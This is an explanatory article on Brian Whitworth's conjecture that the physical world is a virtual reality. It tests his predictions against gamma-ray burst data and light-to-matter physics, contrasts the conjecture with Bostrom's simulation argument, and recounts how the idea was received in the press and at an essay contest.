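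An experiment alone could hardly settle the matter, because experimenters only ever have a finite list of results, and a program can reproduce any finite list by storing it. The evidence would have to come through a well-tested theory which implied that some process is uncomputable. Even then, people could interpret it in two ways. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of possible signs of technology elsewhere in the universe, discusses spacetimes around rotating black holes that might allow computations beyond any ordinary computer. It notes that discovering such computations could count against the simulation hypothesis, or could mean that advanced civilisations have better computers than we imagined. Whitworth assumes that processing works the same way in all worlds, which commits him to the first interpretation. Without that assumption, the discovery could not show his conjecture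 to be wrong.

The same review suggests a test that could support Whitworth's conjecture. If physicists found that states requiring too much computation systematically fail to occur in nature, that would look like the effect of a processor with limited capacity. Present evidence points the other way, since quantum systems seem to require a great deal of computation by the standards of ordinary computers.

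### Continuous or infinite space

Whitworth treats information as a choice among a finite number of options, so a world made of it must have a smallest unit and a finite size. He says his model is "immediately falsified" if the world turns out to be continuous or infinitely large. McCabe had already drawn similar predictions from the idea that our universe is a program on a digital computer. McCabe was referring to these predictions, not to uncomputable physics, in the passage Whitworth quotes to show that the conjecture is falsifiable. McCabe adds that if both predictions came true, the hypothesis would still be only a possibility.

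Infinite size is hard to observe, because light has had time to reach us only from a finite region. But we can check Whitworth's claims that space is the three-dimensional surface of a four-dimensional ball and that radiation from the big bang has gone round it many times. Cosmologists have found that space is flat to within about one per cent. Even if it curves as much as that measurement allows, a trip around the universe would be about 900 billion light years long, while the oldest light we can see has covered about 46 billion, allowing for the expansion of space. So space could have this shape if it is large enough, but the radiation hasn't gone round it even once.

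Continuity is no easier to establish. An experiment can show that any pixels must be smaller than a certain size, but it can't rule out a finer grid. Whitworth sets the pixel size at the Planck length, which is far too small to examine directly. But tiny effects can add up as light travels a long way. Some theories of quantum gravity predict that the speed of light depends slightly on its energy, so photons of different energies that set out together would arrive at different times.

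On 9 October 2022, the Large High Altitude Air Shower Observatory (LHAASO) in China observed the early afterglow of GRB 221009A, the brightest gamma-ray burst on record. Its light had travelled for about two billion years. If a photon's speed fell in proportion to its energy and reached zero at the Planck energy, about 1.2 × 10²⁸ electronvolts, a photon of 10¹² electronvolts would have arrived five or six seconds late. In *Stringent Tests of Lorentz Invariance Violation from LHAASO Observations of GRB 221009A*, the LHAASO Collaboration (2024) found no such delay and concluded that, if light does slow in this way, its speed would reach zero only at more than ten times the Planck energy.

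Other analyses of the burst broadly agree. *Lorentz Invariance Violation Limits from GRB 221009A* (Piran and Ofengeim, 2023) puts the limit at about six Planck energies. *Constraints on Lorentz invariance violation from the LHAASO observation of GRB 221009A* (Yang, Bi and Yin, 2023) finds strong limits if higher-energy light travels more slowly than lower-energy light, and weaker ones if it travels faster.

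This excludes only one kind of grainy space. On a simple regular lattice, the delay grows with the square of the energy, not in direct proportion to it. With a spacing of one Planck length, even a photon of 10¹³ electronvolts would arrive only a few quadrillionths of a second late. The LHAASO limit on effects of this kind is 6 × 10⁻⁸ of the Planck energy, which rules out such a lattice only if its spacing is tens of millions of Planck lengths or more.

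There should be no delay on Whitworth's own grid, because he says it keeps photons on the same path in order, like the cars of a train, so that "no photon can overtake another". The burst is consistent with this, as it is with ordinary relativity. But the rule fails in glass, where red light travels faster than blue light, so a red photon that enters just behind a blue one can come out in front. Whitworth would have to limit the rule to empty space, or let the load on the grid depend on the colour of the light.

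### Making matter out of light

Whitworth puts most weight on the prediction that colliding light of the highest possible frequency in a vacuum will create permanent matter. He thinks this would overturn particle-based physics, and he urges physicists to "stop smashing matter together and start colliding light".

Standard physics already allows light to turn into matter. Gregory Breit and John Wheeler calculated in 1934 that two photons with enough energy can collide to produce an electron and its antiparticle, a positron. In a head-on collision between photons of equal energy, each needs at least 511,000 electronvolts. In 2021 the STAR collaboration at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States reported more than 6,000 such pairs. The photons came from the intense fields around gold nuclei that passed each other at nearly the speed of light.

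Whitworth mentions the Breit–Wheeler process but describes the electron–positron pairs it produces as temporary. An electron and a positron destroy each other if they meet, but both last indefinitely if they fly apart into empty space, so known physics already allows light to produce permanent matter. The new part of his prediction is that the collision leaves an electron without a positron.

The experiment also needs far more energy than anyone has a realistic way to produce. Whitworth's photons have a wavelength of two Planck lengths, which gives each an energy of about 4 × 10²⁸ electronvolts, as much as a tonne and a half of TNT. The Large Hadron Collider, the most powerful accelerator, reaches about 1.4 × 10¹³ electronvolts per collision, nearly 3,000 trillion times less. Even the most energetic cosmic ray on record had about 100 million times less energy than one of these photons.

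The predicted result is also hard to square with well-tested laws:

- Charge: photons have none and an electron has one negative unit, so something else must carry away a positive unit.
- Spin: two photons always have a whole-number total of angular momentum, while a lone electron always has a half-unit left over.
- Energy: two equal photons meeting head-on have no overall momentum, so a single particle made from them would sit still, and all their energy would have to become its mass. By E = mc² it would weigh about a seventh of a milligram, some 10²³ times as much as an electron.

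The charge problem arises within Whitworth's model too. He describes charge as a remainder, the negative values left after the loop has cancelled everything it can. But each photon brings equal amounts of positive and negative, and he proposes that a single law, the conservation of processing, underlies the conservation of charge. If the electron keeps a surplus of negative values, the matching positive ones must still exist somewhere.

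Whitworth has a motive for leaving out the positron. Physicists have long wondered why the universe contains so much matter and so little antimatter, and he answers that the first event on the grid happened to run in the direction that makes matter. That might explain why electrons are preferred to positrons, but it doesn't balance the charge. If he adds a positron to balance it, his prediction becomes hard to distinguish from Breit and Wheeler's.

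General relativity suggests another outcome, since so much energy in so small a space should form a black hole with a radius of about 13 Planck lengths. Whitworth makes nearly the same point elsewhere in the paper when he explains why nobody can use ever shorter wavelengths to look inside a pixel.

### Different processors with the same output

Even a successful derivation of physics from the grid would not show whether the grid or some other machine produced the world. A reader raised this problem when Whitworth entered an essay contest in 2011. The reader, who had long experience of designing hardware and software, doubted that anyone could reverse-engineer the world, because a designer could build a completely different machine, with analogue, digital and even mechanical parts, that gave identical output.

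Whitworth conceded that most computing experts would probably agree. He answered that programmers do infer processing from inputs and outputs, that one doesn't know what is impossible until one tries, and that "so far it seems to be working". This supports the hope of finding a program that fits, but it doesn't answer the reader's complaint that many programs would fit. The astrophysicist Franco Vazza reached a similar limit in 2025. He calculated that a universe with our physics could not simulate even the Earth in detail but, according to *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, accepted that no scientific test could settle the question if the simulators' universe had different laws. He suggested that conscious beings inside the arcade game Pac-Man could never work out that our world has gravity or a third dimension.

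One of Whitworth's own examples supports the reader's case. To explain virtual time, he says a game that takes twenty minutes on an old computer might take two seconds on a new one, but a character inside would notice no difference because both machines run the same number of cycles. From inside, the character could learn the rules of the game but not which computer was running it.

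## How the conjecture differs from Bostrom's simulation argument, and how it was received

Whitworth's conjecture is easy to confuse with the simulation argument, which Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at the University of Oxford, published in 2003 as *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* Both men take seriously the idea that a computation produces the world we see. But Bostrom's argument depends on how many simulated minds there are compared with unsimulated ones, not on the speed of light, quantum randomness or the big bang.

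### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom supposes that a technologically mature civilisation, which he calls posthuman, could run ancestor simulations. These are computer simulations of its own past, detailed enough for the people in them to be conscious. He argues that at least one of three propositions is true:

1. Almost every civilisation like ours dies out before it becomes posthuman.
2. Almost no posthuman civilisation runs a significant number of ancestor simulations.
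3. We almost certainly live in a computer simulation.

Let p be the share of civilisations that become posthuman, i the share of those that run ancestor simulations, and n the average number that each of those runs. If every history, real or simulated, contains about the same number of people, then the fraction of simulated minds is

f = (p × i × n) / (p × i × n + 1)

Suppose that one civilisation in a thousand becomes posthuman, that one in a thousand of those runs ancestor simulations, and that each of these runs a billion. Then p × i × n is 1,000, so there are a thousand simulated histories for every real one, and f is 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9 per cent. Most minds would be unsimulated only if fewer than one civilisation in a billion ran simulations. Since n could be enormous, f must be close to one unless p or i is close to zero, which gives the three propositions.

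Bostrom uses what he calls the bland indifference principle to get from the fraction of simulated minds to what we should believe about ourselves. If simulated minds make up 99.9 per cent of all minds with experiences like ours, and we can't tell which kind we are, he thinks we should be 99.9 per cent confident that we are simulated. One objection is that we might live before anyone has built a simulation. Bostrom (2025) answers in *The Simulation Argument FAQ* that if everyone with such experiences guessed this, almost everyone would be wrong.

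The argument also assumes that a conscious mind can run on a computer. Even if that is true, the argument doesn't show that we live in a simulation, a claim known as the simulation hypothesis. Bostrom gives that claim a "substantial probability" but usually declines to name a figure. He says that many people find one of the three propositions obviously true but disagree about which, and that many if not all of them are overconfident.

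### Five differences

| | Bostrom | Whitworth |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of argument | Compares the numbers of simulated and unsimulated minds | Matches features of physics with features of computing |
| Conclusion | At least one of three propositions is true | The physical world is a virtual reality |
| What does the computing | Computers that an advanced civilisation builds in a physical world | Something non-physical that he leaves unspecified |
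| What it computes | Minds, and enough of their surroundings to convince them | Everything physical, down to each photon |
| What would count as evidence | Mainly signs that civilisations do or don't survive and run simulations | Physics that processing explains, or that it could not produce |

The two arguments depend on very different evidence. If we learned that some technology destroys nearly every civilisation that discovers it, early extinction would become more likely and the simulation hypothesis less likely. Whitworth's case would not change, because it does not depend on the future of any civilisation.

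Bostrom allows that simulators could give us direct evidence, such as a window that pops up in front of us and announces that we live in a simulation, but he expects little from experiments in physics. Silas Beane and colleagues proposed in 2014 that a simulation running on a lattice might leave a pattern in the directions of the most energetic cosmic rays. Bostrom replies that covering the whole observable universe with a uniform lattice would be "wildly computationally profligate", and that clever simulators would instead generate plausible impressions for their inhabitants. Whitworth proposes roughly the kind of universe-wide grid that Bostrom thinks simulators would avoid.

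Bostrom and Whitworth also disagree about outside interference. Bostrom's simulators can hide a mistake by editing the memories of anyone who noticed it, or by rerunning the simulation from an earlier point. Whitworth's 2007 paper requires a virtual world like ours to run without further input once it has started, since outside input would amount to a miracle. He needs something like this rule because his evidence comes from physics, and we could learn little from experiments in a world whose operators kept correcting the results.

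The difference over who does the computing was less clear at first. The 2007 paper's definition of a virtual reality also covers an ancestor simulation. Whitworth excludes such simulations separately, citing Bostrom and placing the idea that another virtual reality created ours "outside the scope" of his theory. By 2011 he was calling the processing non-physical, and he told a reader that one virtual reality creating another was "science fiction not science".

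That summary of Bostrom is odd, because his argument starts with a physical civilisation. He also considers the possibility of simulations inside simulations, but his argument doesn't depend on them.

### The figures Whitworth borrows

Whitworth uses two of Bostrom's figures to argue that the computing power needed to run a universe is enormous but "not inconceivable". By those figures, simulating all of human history would take fewer than 10³⁶ calculations, and a planet-sized computer could do 10⁴² a second.

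The smaller figure covers only human brains. Bostrom multiplied 100 billion people by 50 years each, 30 million seconds a year, and between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations a second per brain. The upper end comes to 1.5 × 10³⁷, about fifteen times the figure he gave, but the planet-sized computer could still simulate a billion human histories in a little over four hours. He expected the brains to need the most computation, because simulators could leave out the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior and store distant stars in a compressed form. He called simulating the entire universe down to the quantum level infeasible without radically new physics.

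Whitworth's conjecture requires simulating the entire universe. In 2002 Seth Lloyd estimated that the visible universe could have performed at most about 10¹²⁰ elementary operations since the big bang. If a simulation had to match that number, Bostrom's planet-sized computer would need 10⁷⁸ seconds, and the universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. Bostrom's figures therefore don't support the claim for which Whitworth cites them.

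Franco Vazza's 2025 paper shows how fast the energy needed for a simulation grows with the amount of detail. A region's size and energy limit how much information it can hold, and for the Earth the limit is about 10⁷⁵ bits. Processing a bit also takes a minimum amount of energy, which falls with temperature. Even at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, the temperature of the radiation left over from the big bang, processing the Earth's bits once would take about 2.5 × 10⁵² joules, the energy released by converting the mass of some 140,000 suns. Doing the same for the visible universe would take more energy than the universe contains. Vazza also considered a coarser Earth, detailed enough only to match observations of high-energy neutrinos, and still found the requirements far out of reach.

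Bostrom replies that critics who assume a fully comprehensive simulation "miss the point". Simulators don't have to track a neutrino through the Earth if they can give physicists a convincing detector reading. This seems right as a defence of his own argument, although nobody knows how much computation a convincing world would need.

Whitworth can't give the same reply, because on his account the system calculates every path of every photon. He has to say instead that the processor's world isn't bound by our physics, which Vazza's calculation doesn't rule out. When a commenter objected in 2008 that simulating the universe would take a computer bigger than the universe, he replied only "So?"

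### Does either argument support the other?

Signs of computation in physics do not necessarily make Bostrom's simulation hypothesis more likely. An ancestor simulation copies the simulators' own past, so its physics should look like theirs. If light has a top speed in our world, it probably has one in theirs too, and the simulators copied it. The limit would then not be evidence about their computer. The matches Whitworth draws between physics and computing could favour a simulation only if they were side effects of the machinery, and the simulators' world would then have to differ from ours in those same respects.

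Counting ancestor simulations doesn't help Whitworth either. Such simulations are numerous only because they leave out most of physics and so need little computation. Aaronson points out that if the simulators live in a larger universe than ours, they aren't our descendants. To estimate how likely such beings are, we would need prior probabilities for different chains of simulations, which he says he doesn't have.

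The two arguments also rely differently on our knowledge of computers. Critics have asked how Bostrom can rely on what we know about computing if we may be living in a simulation. He answers that if we aren't in one, the evidence is sound and the argument works, and if we are, the simulation hypothesis is already true, so at least one of his three propositions holds either way. Whitworth can't give the same answer, because he needs the outside processor to work like our computers, which are part of its output if his conjecture is true.

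Both ideas could still be true. Whitworth says his conjecture leaves the equations of physics unchanged, so a civilisation inside his virtual world could build planet-sized computers and run ancestor simulations. He might doubt that anyone in those simulations would be conscious, since he argued in 2011 that the standard design of computers rules out the self-awareness an "I" needs. But his own example of game characters who begin to think works only if some kind of processing can produce minds. McCabe's objection that a digital simulation is only ever activity in circuits therefore counts against both arguments.

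### The press in January 2008

Whitworth's paper reached a wide audience through the technology news site Slashdot. On 4 January 2008, the user holy_calamity (2008) posted *Scientist Suggests We Explore 'Universe is a VR Simulation' Theory*, which introduced Whitworth as a "New Zealand physicist" and drew more than 1,100 comments. One commenter defended the paper by appealing to Bostrom's arguments. Others objected that whoever ran the simulation could fix any flaw we found and rewrite our memories. This is a reasonable worry about Bostrom's simulators, but no one could make such repairs to a world that runs without further input.

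Three days later, Boing Boing's *Our universe as virtual reality* (2008) made the same connection. It credited Bostrom with a mathematical argument for the theory that our reality is a simulation, then presented Whitworth's as "another new paper". Universe Today's *Our Virtual Reality Universe* didn't mention Bostrom, but compared the idea to *Tron* and *The Matrix*.

The sharpest criticism came from Justin Mullins on *New Scientist*'s technology blog. In an extract that survives in Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *You're not real*, Mullins complained that Whitworth says the universe booted up but ignores the questions a "Big Boot" would raise. In further passages quoted in Computerworld's *This virtual world*, he wrote that the hypothesis was "pure philosophy" without predictions to distinguish it from other theories, and that physicists would almost certainly ignore it. He compared it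 to Bohm's theory, which also made no new predictions and which most physicists rejected as needlessly complicated.

Whitworth replied in the same article that Mullins's claim that he avoided the question of testing was "simply not true", and suggested that Mullins might not have read past the abstract. Whitworth was right that the 2007 paper discusses testing at some length, but Mullins had a point about predictions. In the paper, Whitworth names one kind of discovery that would refute the conjecture. He also predicts that nobody will find hidden variables, but many physicists who believe in an objective world expect the same. His proposal to make matter by colliding light came later.

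Computerworld also printed his replies to other bloggers. When asked who the programmer was, he said, "How should I know?" When told the idea was crazy, he agreed but said that this did not make it untrue.

### Journals and the essay prize

Whitworth could not get the work published in the British physics journal whose referee objected to it. He published the longer restatement of his case in *Quantum Biosystems* in 2010 and the 2011 paper in *Prespacetime Journal*, neither of which is a mainstream physics journal.

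He had more success with the Foundational Questions Institute (FQxI), which funds research on the foundations of physics. In its 2011 essay contest on whether reality is digital or analog, Whitworth won one of ten fourth prizes, below eight higher awards. The prize shows that the judges thought the essay worth reading, but not that they agreed with it. Another fourth prize went to the physicist Julian Barbour for *Bit from It*, which reverses Wheeler's slogan and argues that information derives from things. On FQxI's forum, Whitworth thanked the members for their tolerance of "oddball papers".

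Another objection from the contest discussion was that an unknowable processor might as well be God. The commenter, writing as a physicist, asked what test could distinguish "God creates everything that we see" from "Information processing creates everything that we see".

Whitworth replied that many ideas go beyond what we can see but don't bring in God, including string theory, the many-worlds interpretation and Bostrom's simulation hypothesis. He called it a double standard to accept string theory's extra dimensions but not his. This argument works against someone who accepts those ideas, but the commenter wanted to keep both God and the multiverse out of physics. Whitworth then pointed out that nobody can observe a quantum wave directly either. That is a better comparison, although physicists accept quantum waves because the equations for them predict what instruments will record.

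Whitworth gives a stronger answer elsewhere in the same discussion, where he says that creationism proposes an all-powerful cause while he is trying to specify a program. An all-powerful God could have made any world, but a processor with finite resources could not make an infinite or continuous one, so the conjecture does rule something out. How much more content it has than "God did it" depends on how much of the program Whitworth can specify and whether he keeps to the limits he has set for the processor.

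### Later citations and a new name

The philosophers Micah Summers and Marcus Arvan later grouped Whitworth's work with Arvan's 2014 proposal that our world resembles a peer-to-peer game. In such a game, no central computer holds the official version, and each player's machine runs its own copy. Arvan suggested that small differences between the copies would account for quantum uncertainty. His proposal is closer to Whitworth's than Bostrom's is, because Arvan, like Whitworth, starts from puzzles in physics and looks for a computer architecture that would produce them.

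Whitworth moved away from the language of virtual reality. In 2011 he called his position "virtualism", and he later settled on "quantum realism". The new name emphasizes what he thinks does exist, the quantum processing, rather than the physical world it produces. He reused the 2007 paper's title for the first chapter of a longer work, *Quantum Realism*.
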